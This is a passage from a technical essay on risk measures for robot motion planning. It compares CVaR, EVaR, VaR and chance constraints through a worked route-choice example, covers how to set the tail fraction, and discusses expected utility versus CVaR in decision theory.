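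EVaR is outside the family because it lacks comonotone additivity, although it obeys the four coherence rules and law invariance. No mixture of CVaRs therefore reproduces it in every case. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, proves that there is a best comonotone measure among those that never exceed it. If the agency used EVaR, it could grant a discount for two robots that always fail together. An operator planning for one robot may not care, but somebody setting a deposit for a fleet should care.

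### What goes wrong without the rules

Mean plus variance, E[Z] + β Var(Z), is popular in robotics and easy to explain. Majumdar and Pavone test it with β = 1 on two controllers and four equally likely disturbances:

| | ω₁ | ω₂ | ω₃ | ω₄ | Mean | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z, controller π | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Z′, controller π′ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.6875 | 3.4375 |

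Controller π never costs more than π′ and costs less under the first disturbance, yet the criterion selects π′. Choosing π′ raises the lowest cost from 1 to 2, which adds 0.25 to the mean but subtracts 0.5625 from the variance. The criterion counts an unusually low cost as risk, so it can favor a controller that raises that cost. It still selects π′ if the standard deviation replaces the variance, with values of 3.58 for π′ and 3.62 for π.

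The same thing happens on route A, where the mean plus variance is 21 + 99 = 120. If the robot wasted one extra unit of fuel on every safe trip, the total would fall to about 119, because the smaller gap between the cost of a safe trip and the cost of a collision would lower the variance. Majumdar and Pavone say that, of their rules, the criterion satisfies only law invariance. It also satisfies translation invariance, since adding a constant to every cost does not change the variance, but that does not prevent this behaviour.

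Their other example concerns VaR, at α = 0.3:

| | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.2 | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Z′ | 1 | 1.99 | 10¹⁰ | 1.99 | 6.7 × 10⁹ |

Z′ is preferable under VaR because it costs 0.01 less in the middle column, even though it carries a one-in-five chance of losing ten billion. VaR is monotone, translation invariant and positively homogeneous, but it is not subadditive, which an owner with several robots could exploit.

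Suppose six robots each make one independent trip by route A. The agency sets deposits by VaR at α = 0.05 and requires 20 for each robot, or 120 in all. If the robots are registered as a single fleet, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. This exceeds 5%, so the VaR of the joint cost is 5 × 20 + 120 = 220. The owner can save 100 by registering the robots separately, although the risk to the public is the same. With CVaR, the separate deposits total 240 and the joint deposit is about 223, so the owner gains nothing by splitting the fleet.

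### Chance constraints

Many motion planners minimise expected cost and handle danger separately by limiting the probability of a bad event, P(Z > z) ≤ α. This *chance constraint* is equivalent to VaR_α(Z) ≤ z, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as VaR.

A limit on collision probability works well when the only question is whether the robot collides. A limit of 5% permits route A and a limit of 0.5% rules it out, and nobody has to assign a cost to a collision. CVaR would add nothing here. With a cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the CVaR of a route with collision probability p is p/α, up to a maximum of 1, so a limit on CVaR is just another limit on p.

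A limit on the probability of a bad event treats a 1% chance of a scraped bumper the same as a 1% chance of a wrecked robot. In *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Rockafellar (2007) objects that the permitted probability alone does not determine whether a violation is an inconvenience or a disaster. He also notes that the probability can be a nonconvex or even discontinuous function of the plan, which makes the best plan hard to find.

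A limit on CVaR can replace the chance constraint because CVaR is never below VaR, so any plan with CVaR_α(Z) ≤ z also satisfies P(Z > z) ≤ α. Akella and colleagues suggest a cost equal to the negative of the robot's smallest distance to any obstacle. A chance constraint on that cost limits how often the robot comes within, say, half a metre, while CVaR also depends on how much closer it comes. The CVaR limit is stricter. For example, Route A costs more than 30 on only 1% of runs, so it meets a 5% limit on the chance of exceeding 30, but its CVaR of 40 fails a limit of 30.

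As Sarykalin and colleagues point out, VaR's indifference to severity is sometimes useful. When a model describes the extreme tail badly, VaR leaves out the poorly estimated part, and estimates of VaR from data are more stable than estimates of CVaR. On route A, CVaR is 20 + 0.2M for a collision penalty M, so raising the penalty from 100 to 300 raises CVaR from 40 to 80, and any error in M also changes CVaR. VaR stays at 20 whatever the penalty. This stability is useful for a cost such as travel time, where a few extreme readings may be sensor errors. For collisions, though, VaR leaves out the events that the planner has to avoid.

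### Coherent does not mean cautious

Expected cost obeys all six rules, and so does the worst case. The rules exclude certain inconsistencies and leave the degree of caution open.

Sarykalin and colleagues treat caution separately from coherence, and call a measure *averse* if it gives every uncertain cost a value above its mean. CVaR is averse for every α below 1, but expected cost is not. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is averse but not coherent, and VaR is neither, as its value of 20 for route A shows. A designer planning for rare collisions needs a measure that is both coherent and averse. These properties apply to a single judgement made before the run starts, and they do not guarantee *time consistency*, which means that a plan judged better in every possible future is also judged better now.

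There is a good argument for CVaR as the default. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti note that it is the smallest coherent, law-invariant measure that never falls below VaR, so it adds the least possible pessimism for someone who accepts VaR as a minimum and wants coherence. EVaR suits a designer who wants more caution at the same α or has very many sampled scenarios. The usual linear program for CVaR grows with the number of samples, whereas the EVaR problem keeps the same number of variables and constraints. In the rover experiments of Ahmadi and colleagues, the 20-by-20 grid took 6.6 seconds with EVaR, over a third less than with CVaR. Majumdar and Pavone suggest instead inferring the measure from how people judge risk in the same kind of task.

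They also doubt that all their rules apply to every task. Subadditivity and comonotone additivity concern diversification, and a robot cannot always diversify. For example, a humanoid might minimise the sum of a penalty Z for leaning its torso away from the vertical and a penalty Z′ for letting its gaze drift from a target. The robot cannot do either task without the other, so the separate risks ρ(Z) and ρ(Z′) have no clear meaning, and neither does a rule that compares their sum with ρ(Z + Z′). They leave open whether to drop or replace the two rules for such low-level control tasks. The objection is weak for choosing between routes or deploying a fleet, because the trips and robots are separate. Even in low-level control, dropping subadditivity has a practical drawback, since a positively homogeneous measure without it is not convex.

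Positive homogeneity requires that multiplying every cost by a positive constant multiplies the risk by the same constant. Majumdar and Pavone defend this as a change of units, which is convincing for dollars and cents. But the requirement also applies when the losses themselves are ten times larger, and an operator who can pay for one wrecked robot may go bankrupt over ten. A planner that uses a positively homogeneous risk measure has to account for this in the costs, by assigning ten wrecks more than ten times the cost of one.

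### Check what α means before using a formula

Papers disagree about symbols, and a misreading can turn a cautious planner into a nearly risk-neutral one. To average the worst 5% of outcomes, a reader has to enter a different number depending on the source:

| Source | Symbol | Meaning | Value for the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and Pavone | α | tail fraction | 0.05 |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | ε | tail fraction, under the name "confidence level" | 0.05 |
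| Akella and colleagues | β | tail fraction | 0.05 |
| Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti | 1 − α | confidence level | 0.95 |
| Sarykalin and colleagues | α | confidence level | 0.95 |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | β | confidence level | 0.95 |

Rockafellar and Uryasev's paper has α as the cost threshold, written z in this section. Majumdar and Pavone describe CVaR as an average over the "upper (1−α)-tail", meaning the worst fraction α.

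The limit of a risk measure also depends on whether it is applied to rewards or costs. *RASR* (2022), a paper on risk-averse MDPs, measures rewards, so its EVaR lies below the mean and tends towards the smallest possible value, the essential infimum, as caution increases. This is correct because the smallest reward is the worst. The longer rover paper by Ahmadi and colleagues mistakenly prints the same limit for costs as ε approaches 0. On route A, that limit would give the most cautious planner a risk of 20, and that planner would drive into the gap. The correct limit for a cost is the largest possible value, the essential supremum, which is 120 on route A. Their shorter paper prints it correctly for EVaR.

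Route A is a convenient test for CVaR code. The average over the worst 5% should be 40. If somebody enters 0.05 into software that expects a confidence level, the program averages the worst 95% instead and returns 21.05, which is below 22, so the planner takes A. An answer of exactly 21 suggests that the code averages every outcome at or above VaR.

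## Setting the tail fraction, and what it protects against

With α = 0.05, a planner that uses CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes. This setting also allows for errors in the planner's probabilities of up to a factor of 1/α, or 20. A designer can therefore base α on measurements of those errors, but the protection doesn't extend to errors beyond that factor.

### The worst case over altered probabilities

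Every coherent risk measure, as noted earlier, is a worst-case expected cost over a set of distributions:

ρ(Z) = max over Q in the set of E_Q[Z]

Each distribution Q in the set gives new probabilities to the same outcomes, and the set surrounds the planner's own distribution P. Majumdar and Pavone call the set the *risk envelope*. One can picture an adversary who wants the robot to do badly and may replace P with any distribution in the envelope. Each coherent measure then corresponds to a rule about which distributions the adversary may choose.

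For CVaR, the adversary may make no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as before:

Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω, with the Q(ω) adding up to 1.

The adversary's best plan is to multiply the probability of the costliest outcome by the full factor of 1/α, then do the same for the next costliest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. The remaining outcomes get probability zero. This leaves only the worst fraction α of the original distribution, with its outcomes in their original proportions, so the result is the average cost over that tail. On route A at α = 0.05, the collision's probability rises from 1% to 20%, which gives the CVaR of 40 found earlier.

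For EVaR, the limit is on relative entropy: Σ Q(ω) ln(Q(ω)/P(ω)) may not exceed −ln α. The factor Q/P enters only through its logarithm, so the adversary can multiply a tiny probability by several hundred. At α = 0.05, the two measures treat a single kind of collision as follows:

| Collision probability in the model | Counted by CVaR as | Counted by EVaR as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 53% |
| 1% | 20% | 77% |
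| 4% | 80% | 97% |
| 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

The two measures differ most on very rare collisions, whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

### An adversary with one budget for the whole run

A robot's total cost comes from a chain of transitions, and Chow and colleagues worked out what the adversary may do to each of them. At step t the adversary multiplies the probability of the next state by a factor δₜ, keeping the probabilities out of each state equal to 1 in total. Along any run, the factors must satisfy

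δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ η.

The highest expected total cost that the adversary can reach is then the CVaR of the total cost at α = 1/η.

The proof starts from the probability of a run, which is the product of its transition probabilities. The adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor, so it multiplies the run's probability by the product of those factors. That product lies between 0 and η for every run, and its average over runs under the original model is 1 because the new probabilities must still add up to 1. These are the two conditions that define CVaR's set, applied to whole runs instead of single outcomes.

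The last step needs an adversary who remembers the run so far, although the factors in Chow and colleagues' notation depend only on the current state. Suppose a robot meets two independent hazards, each adding a cost of 1 with probability one half, and the state does not record whether the first happened. At α = 0.75, the CVaR of the total cost is 4/3. An adversary with a memory can reach this value by making the second hazard certain whenever the first did not happen, but one who sees only the current state can reach at most 7/6. The equality holds if the state includes the cost so far.

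The adversary's budget covers the whole run, so if it makes an early slip 20 times as likely, it cannot make any later event on that run likelier. An adversary that can act afresh at every step has no such limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) shows that applying CVaR at every step of planning leads to the Bellman equation of a robust MDP, in which the adversary picks new transition probabilities separately for each state and action.

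The two adversaries give very different results on the journey of 50 legs, each with a 1% chance of collision. The average journey has half a collision, and the worst 5% of journeys have 2.3 on average. An adversary with a fresh factor of 20 on every leg raises each collision probability to 20%, which produces an average of ten collisions per journey. Under the planner's own model, the probability of ten or more collisions is less than one in ten billion. Chow and colleagues criticise the step-by-step adversary for this reason. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that Chow and colleagues' algorithm for the budgeted version can miss the best policy, but the equality still holds for a fixed policy.

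### Choosing α from the possible error

A designer can therefore ask by what factor the model might understate the collision probability, and set α to 1 divided by that factor. For any α of at least 0.01, the CVaR of route A is 20 + 100 × 0.01/α, or 20 + 1/α.

| α | Error allowed for | Collision counted as | CVaR of route A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1% | 21 | A |
| 0.5 | factor 2 | 2% | 22 | tie |
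| 0.2 | factor 5 | 5% | 25 | B |
| 0.05 | factor 20 | 20% | 40 | B |
| 0.01 | factor 100 | 100% | 120 | B |

The planner's choice changes at α = 0.5, because dividing the 1% collision probability by 0.5 gives the break-even probability of 2%. In general, the planner takes a safe detour when α is below p × M divided by the length of the detour. On route A, the planner therefore makes the same choice whether α is 0.05 or 0.2.

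Test data can supply the factor. Suppose the 1% comes from one collision in 100 trips through the gap. A one-sided 95% confidence limit puts the true probability at up to 4.7%, so α should be about 0.2, and the planner takes B. If the 1% comes from ten collisions in 1,000 trips, the limit is 1.7%, α is about 0.6, and the planner takes A, the shorter route, at a CVaR of 21.7. This calculation accounts only for sampling error. If the robot was tested in dry weather but will work in rain, the designer has to add a further factor by judgement.

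A designer can guard against both chance and errors in the model by choosing a smaller tail fraction α. Ni and Lai (2024) show in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* that if the true probabilities may exceed the model's by up to a factor of K, the worst CVaR at α equals the model's ordinary CVaR at α/K. Someone who would use α = 0.2 with a perfect model, but suspects errors of up to a factor of 4, should use 0.05.

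The rule is exact for a single choice such as route A, or when K limits the error in the probability of a whole run. Ni and Lai instead apply K to each transition probability, and the rule then fails for long runs because the errors multiply. If 50 transitions are each 10% more likely than in the model, the run is about 117 times as likely.

They also consider errors whose relative entropy is at most ln κ. In that case the planner uses EVaR at level α/κ^(1/α), which is about 5 in 100 million for α = 0.05 and κ = 2. At that level, EVaR treats the collision on route A as certain, so the rule offers little beyond worst-case planning.

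Using one factor for the whole map is crude when only some of the ground is well surveyed. Ni and Lai therefore define a variant, NCVaR, in which the permitted factor is κ(x,a)/α for state x and action a. With α = 0.2, a designer could set κ to 1 on surveyed ground and 4 elsewhere. A collision with 1% probability would then count as 5% on surveyed ground and 20% elsewhere. The designer still has to supply κ for every state and action.

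### Collisions that the model rules out

Researchers often cite the dual form as the reason that CVaR protects against modelling errors; *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a recent example. The protection covers only outcomes to which the model gives a nonzero probability. Multiplying a probability of zero by twenty still gives zero, so CVaR has the same limitation already noted for EVaR. If the nominal map shows the gap on route A as completely clear, and the model includes no wheel slip, then the CVaR of A is 20 however low α is set, and the planner chooses A.

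Chow and colleagues' theorem does not cover their grid test with shifted obstacles, because a shifted rock makes a crash possible in a cell that the map shows as free. The CVaR policy did much better in that test than the risk-neutral one, presumably because its longer routes kept clear of the rocks.

The simplest remedy is to plan over several maps and include one with the rock in the gap. At each step, Queeney and Benosman average over chance within each candidate model (here, each map), then apply a coherent risk measure across the models only. They prove that this is equivalent to a worst case in which the adversary changes the weights of the models anew at every step. In the earlier example of two maps, there is an 80% chance that the collision probability is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 11%. CVaR over the maps at α = 0.5 doubles the weight of the worse map to 40%, so the collision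 probability counts as 5%, and route A costs 25 instead of the 23 that plain averaging gives.

A designer who has no list of maps can build the set from data. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, point out that CVaR's set surrounds the estimated distribution, so the true one may lie outside it when the estimate is poor. They replace the estimate p̂ with all distributions p that explain nearby data almost as well:

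KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/c) / n

KL is relative entropy, n is the amount of similar past data, and c is a threshold for how plausible p must be. EVaR puts the altered distribution first, but this formula puts the estimate first, so p can give a positive probability to something that has never happened. After n trips without a collision, the collision probability under p can be as high as 1 − c^(1/n). With c = 0.05, this is 26% after ten trips, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000.

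After 100 clean trips on route A, the worst plausible expected cost is 23, so the planner takes B even at α = 1. After 1,000 clean trips, the cost is 20.3 at α = 1 and 26 at α = 0.05. The planner now has two settings, c for uncertainty due to limited data and α for chance, and more data reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. Löhr and colleagues report that their method avoided catastrophic decisions in classification, under shifted data and in reinforcement learning, with little loss in average performance.

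### When every option is riskier than α

A small α can also make a planner accept a much higher risk of collision, because CVaR ignores any increase in the probability of the worst outcome beyond α. Suppose a robot is in a bad position and has two ways out. The first costs 25 and has a 6% chance of collision, and the second costs 20 and has a 50% chance. A collision adds 100 in both cases. At α = 0.05 the CVaRs are 125 and 120, so the planner takes the second way out to save 5 units of fuel. The expected costs are 31 and 70, so a risk-neutral planner correctly takes the first.

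Even on an ordinary mission, CVaR can average only over journeys that end in a crash. A 50-leg journey that stops at the first collision has a 39% chance of ending in one, so this happens whenever α is below 39%.

EVaR does not fix this, because it stops responding at the same point. Delbaen's calculation for a yes-or-no event explains why. Moving all the probability onto an event of probability p takes a relative entropy of −ln p, which is within EVaR's limit of −ln α whenever p is at least α.

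Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2021) show in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* that several policies can share the best CVaR, and they choose the one with the lowest expected cost. If the two ways out used equal fuel, this rule would pick the one with the 6% risk. It does not help in the example above, because 120 is lower than 125 and so there is no tie.

A weighted average of expected cost and CVaR helps. In the example, the safer way out is better by 39 in expected cost and worse by 5 in CVaR, so the planner chooses correctly as long as expected cost has a weight above 11%. This works only if the expected cost includes the cost of collisions. *RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots among moving obstacles, scores each velocity command by its mean progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of a risk score, such as closeness to obstacles. Its mean covers only progress, so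 between two commands with the same CVaR the planner takes the faster one, even if it is dangerous in many more of the predicted futures.

The designer can also raise α. At α = 0.07, the two CVaRs in the example are 111 and 120, so the planner chooses the safer option. This conflicts with the earlier rule that a larger possible error calls for a smaller α. No single α works for a robot that must allow for a twentyfold error and may also have to choose between a 6% and a 50% risk.

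### Letting α vary

*Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes α while the robot moves. Its controller uses a barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot keeps a safe distance from an obstacle. The controller averages this number over the worst fraction α of predicted obstacle positions and limits how fast the average may shrink from one step to the next. In a crowd, a small α can leave the robot with no control that meets this limit, so at each step the controller takes the smallest α that permits at least one, up to a cap based on 0.5.

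In simulations with five moving obstacles, the adaptive controller reached the goal in 92% of runs and collided in 5.8%. With α fixed at 0.01, the same controller reached the goal in 68% and collided in 0.7%, and in nearly all its other failures it found no permitted control. With α fixed at 0.99, it reached the goal in 74% and collided in 5.2%. Adapting α let the robot finish more often than either fixed value did, but it collided about as often as with α at 0.99, which is almost risk-neutral. Wang and colleagues did not test any fixed value between 0.01 and 0.99. Their safety proof holds only at the cap, and a CVaR limit with α at 0.5 guarantees no more than an even chance of keeping the safe distance at each step.

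*DiffCVaR*, a follow-up by Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026), reports less favourable results for the 2025 rule, which succeeded in 52% of runs with 20 obstacles, against 55% for a fixed α. The new method trains a neural network to choose an extra safety margin and a separate α for each of the three nearest obstacles, with the α values summing to 0.5. It succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 84.8% when both the division of α and the margin were fixed. Restoring only the adaptive α gave 85.4%, well within the noise of 500 runs, while restoring only the adaptive margin gave 92%. Most of the gain came from the margin, and adapting α helped only in combination with it.

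The formal guarantee in *DiffCVaR* multiplies a safety probability over all steps, which gives practically zero for a run of about 70 steps at these settings. The simulator also gave the planner the true distribution of the obstacles' movements. The 97% is therefore evidence about crowded spaces with a correct model, and the experiments did not test how well a varying α works when the model is wrong.

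## Deciding between a higher collision penalty and a risk measure

If a planner takes route A but its designer would prefer route B, the designer can either raise the collision penalty and keep minimising expected cost, or leave the penalty at 100 and minimise CVaR. For a single rare collision, the two changes produce the same plan. In more complex cases they produce different plans, and which to prefer depends partly on a debate about rational choice that economists and philosophers have had since the 1950s.

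### The case for keeping the average

A theorem about ranking gambles, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, gives a better reason to use expected cost than convenience. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026), which presents the proof in a form that a computer can check, lists the theorem's conditions as rationality, continuity and independence. Rationality means that a person can compare any two gambles and never ranks gambles in a circle. Continuity means that a strict preference survives adding a small enough chance of something much better or much worse.

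CVaR violates the *independence* condition. Suppose a person prefers X to Y, and a lottery gives them their choice of X or Y with probability p and a third outcome W otherwise. Independence requires them to still prefer X, whatever W and p are, as long as p is not zero. The usual defence is that the choice makes no difference if W happens, and the person faces X and Y exactly as before if it doesn't.

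According to the theorem, a person meets the three conditions exactly when we can assign each outcome a number such that the person always ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Economists call these numbers utilities, and with the sign reversed they are costs. Only their zero point and unit are arbitrary.

These numbers come from the person's choices, so they need not be sums of money. Suppose an operator would send a robot through the gap on route A only if the collision probability were below 0.1%. The detour costs 2, so the operator's collision penalty is 2/0.001 = 2,000, even if the repair bill is 100. If the operator obeys the three conditions, the same penalty gives the right answer in every other choice that involves such a collision. Applying CVaR to costs on this scale would count the operator's aversion to collisions twice, because the penalty already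 includes it.

Large fleets provide a more practical defence of expected cost. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 independent trips a day. On route A the daily total averages 210,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,000, and on route B it is always 220,000. The worst 5% of days on route A cost about 212,000 on average, so an operator who applies CVaR to the daily total still chooses A. If each vehicle applies CVaR to its own trip instead, they all take B, and the fleet's average daily cost is 10,000 higher. Route A has the lower CVaR of the daily total only above around 500 trips, so an operator making fewer trips with the same α should take B.

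This argument fails if the collisions have a common cause. If a shared sensor fault made them all happen on one day in a hundred, route A would cost 200,000 on 99 days and 1,200,000 on the other, and the CVaR of the daily total would be 400,000. The argument also assumes that the operator bears the losses, but a pedestrian whom the robot hits gets no share of the fleet's savings.

### When the two remedies are the same

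Take a route with a fixed cost c and a single possible collision, with penalty M and a probability p no greater than α. Its CVaR is

c + (p/α) × M = c + p × (M/α).

The left side multiplies the probability by 1/α, and the right side is the expected cost with the penalty multiplied by 1/α. On route A at α = 0.05, CVaR with a penalty of 100 is 40, and expected cost with a penalty of 2,000 is 20 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 40. Planners with these two settings rank every pair of such routes the same way.

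The weighted average of expected cost and CVaR also has an equivalent penalty. With weight w on CVaR, the collision penalty is multiplied by 1 − w + w/α. Routes A and B tied earlier at w = 1/19, or about 5%, where this multiplier is 2. The equivalent penalty is then 200, the same value at which the break-even rule switches to B.

A designer can therefore translate either setting into the other and ask whether it still looks reasonable. Choosing α = 0.05 with a penalty of 100 means refusing to save 2 per trip if doing so causes more than one collision per 1,000 trips.

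### Where they give different answers

The equality holds only if the total probability of loss is at most α. In the table below, every trip has a fixed cost of 20. The middle column uses a collision or wreck penalty of 100, and the last column multiplies every penalty by 20.

| What can go wrong | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Expected cost, penalties × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, 1% | 40 | 40 |
| Collision, 6% | 120 | 140 |
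| Collision, 50% | 120 | 1,020 |
| Wreck, 1%, or scrape costing 10, 4% | 48 | 48 |
| Wreck, 1%, or scrape costing 10, 10% | 48 | 60 |
| Two independent hazards, 4% each | 123 | 180 |

CVaR stops rising once the probability of collision exceeds α, as in the example of the robot choosing between a 6% and a 50% risk of collision. The higher penalty still gives those two risks very different expected costs.

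Graded damage produces a similar effect. Once more than 4% of trips end in a scrape, the extra scrapes fall outside the worst 5% of trips and do not affect CVaR. If the chance of a wreck reached 5%, scrapes would not affect CVaR at all. Under expected cost, a scrape has the same weight however likely a wreck is, and the designer can set a separate penalty for each grade of damage, such as 50 for a scrape and 5,000 for a wreck.

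When a trip has several hazards, CVaR can lead a planner to accept a later risk that it would avoid if that were the only one. Suppose the robot cannot avoid a first hazard with a 4% chance of a collision, but can avoid a second, equally dangerous one by a detour that costs 50. On its own, the second hazard adds 80 to the CVaR, so the detour is worth taking. After the first hazard, it adds only about 23, because the first already fills most of the worst 5% of outcomes, so the planner skips the detour. If the planner instead minimizes expected cost with a collision penalty of 2,000, the second hazard adds 80 in both situations.

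### A reference point that moves

These differences follow from the way CVaR treats losses. Ben‐Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old‐New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, return to a family of criteria that they introduced in 1986, the *optimized certainty equivalents*. For costs, a member of the family has the form

ρ(Z) = min over t of { t + E[g(Z − t)] },

where t is a reference point and g converts the distance from it into disutility. With g(u) = max(u, 0)/α, this is the formula for CVaR given earlier, with t as the owner's reserve. With g(u) = (exp(θu) − 1)/θ, it is Howard and Matheson's certain equivalent. Duality links the whole family to an adversary who alters the probabilities and pays a charge for doing so, based on a generalised form of relative entropy.

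If t is fixed, the criterion is an expected cost on a transformed scale. For CVaR at α = 0.05, every cost up to t scores t, and each unit above t adds 20. With t fixed at 22, route A scores 41.6 and route B scores 22, so the planner chooses B. With t fixed at 20, A scores 40 and B, which always exceeds t by 2, scores 60, so the planner chooses A. Both of these planners satisfy independence. CVaR isn't guaranteed to, because it uses a different t for each route (20 for A and 22 for B) before the scores are compared.

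Street (2009), in *On the Conditional Value-at-Risk Probability-dependent Utility Function*, develops this interpretation for investors, whose critical value is a quantile of their forecast revenue. They regret a result only if it falls below that quantile. The same interpretation explains why CVaR stops rising on the table's third row. Once the probability of a collision exceeds 5%, the reference point jumps from 20 to 120, and the collision no longer counts as a loss relative to it.

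Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, find the same bend in the common practice of maximising expected return subject to a limit on CVaR. The decision-maker behaves like someone with loss aversion, the tendency described by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. A unit below the reference counts 1 + λ/α times as much as a unit above it, where λ is the weight on the limit. In their example, an investor divides money between a safe asset worth 1,030 euros and a share index with a mean of 1,144 and a standard deviation of 249. At α = 0.05, their solution gives a loss-aversion factor of about 6.7.

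Fixing the reference point t also makes computation easier. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, observe that for any fixed t the risk-averse problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with modified rewards, so standard learning software can solve it while an outer loop adjusts t. They transform the reward at each time step instead of the total for the run, so their method guards against bad steps.

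### What giving up independence costs

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a half-closed door. Waiting for someone to open it costs 10. Squeezing through costs nothing on 99% of attempts and 100 on the other 1%. At α = 0.05, the CVaR is 10 for waiting and 20 for squeezing through, so a robot that minimizes CVaR waits.

Now suppose that the door is half closed on only one day in ten, and that the robot fixes its rule for the door the night before. Waiting then has a 10% chance of a cost of 10. Because 10% is more than 5%, the worst 5% of days all have a cost of 10, and the CVaR is still 10. Squeezing through has a 0.1% chance of a cost of 100, which gives a CVaR of 2, so the robot decides to squeeze through.

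| CVaR at α = 0.05 | Door half closed today | Door half closed one day in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 |
| Squeeze through | 20 | 2 |

With a collision penalty of 2,000, the expected cost of waiting is 10 at the door, against 20 for not waiting. The night before, the figures are 1 and 2, so a planner that minimizes expected cost chooses to wait in both cases. The CVaR planner chooses a plan the night before that it would reject at the door, so it is not time-consistent.

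Someone could exploit this by making the robot pay. If the robot can replan at the door, it will wait, a prospect that costs 10 when evaluated the night before. A rule that it cannot change costs 2. The robot would therefore pay up to 8 to be unable to replan, or to avoid learning that the door is half closed until it has committed itself. Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book of that name, describes two such arguments, in which a bookmaker makes an agent pay to switch or pay not to learn something. Whether an agent is vulnerable to them depends on how it handles its later choices. A naive agent takes whatever looks best at each step, a sophisticated one predicts what it will do later and plans around that, and a resolute one settles on a plan and keeps to it. A robot with a stored policy can easily be resolute, although people find this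 hard. A robot that recomputes its plan every second is naive unless it is designed otherwise.

Many people make the same reversal. In Maurice Allais's 1953 example, most people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of a million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that no assignment of utilities to the three prizes can produce both choices. Street shows that an equal mix of expected value and CVaR over the worst 2% can produce them. The sure million scores 1 against 0.945, and the 10% chance of five million scores 0.25 against 0.055. Pure CVaR over the worst 2% does not produce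 both choices, because it scores both options in the second pair as zero.

### Theories that accept the cost

Some theorists respond to these choices by changing the theory. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) drops independence for mixtures of probabilities and requires it for mixtures of payments. Mixing payments means averaging the outcomes of two gambles rank by rank, worst with worst and best with best. A person who satisfies Yaari's axioms values a gamble by ∫ f(G(t)) dt, where G(t) is the chance of receiving more than t and f is a continuous function that never decreases (Experimental Economics Center, 2006).

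This is the distortion formula from the discussion of risk measures, written for gains. The measures that Majumdar and Pavone recommend for robots are thus the cautious members of Yaari's family of measures. They have a consistency that expected utility lacks. Suppose we halve the costs of waiting and of squeezing through, then add half of a third cost to each. If all three costs have the same worst 1% of days, CVaR never changes its ranking of the two options, but a planner with a curved scale of costs may. The drawback is that Yaari's theory treats money as linear, as already noted for positively homogeneous measures.

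Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows both a curved scale and distorted probabilities. It starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function r represents the agent's attitude to risk, and a convex r makes the agent cautious. If the scale is linear, this is the distortion formula with r(p) = 1 − g(1 − p).

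For CVaR at α = 0.05, r(p) is zero up to p = 0.95 and then rises linearly to 1. Because r is flat up to 0.95, CVaR cannot distinguish a 6% risk of collision from a 50% one. The function r(p) = p², a standard example, has no flat part and gives those risks values of 32 and 95. With this function, route A has a value of 21.99, and the planner narrowly prefers it.

Buchak argues for a separate r because people can avoid a gamble for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of having some coffee. Expected utility can represent both preferences only by giving the second cup less value than the first. Similarly, a rover's operator might refuse a gamble because a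 second wreck would end the programme, or because the operator wants a guaranteed minimum, and only the first reason belongs in the collision penalty.

Putting all caution into the scale, as a bend, can also make a mild aversion to small bets absurd at ten times the stakes. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse one between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all. An evaluator that gives 95% weight to the average and 5% to CVaR at α = 0.05 also refuses the first bet, but accepts the second once the prize exceeds about $1,105.

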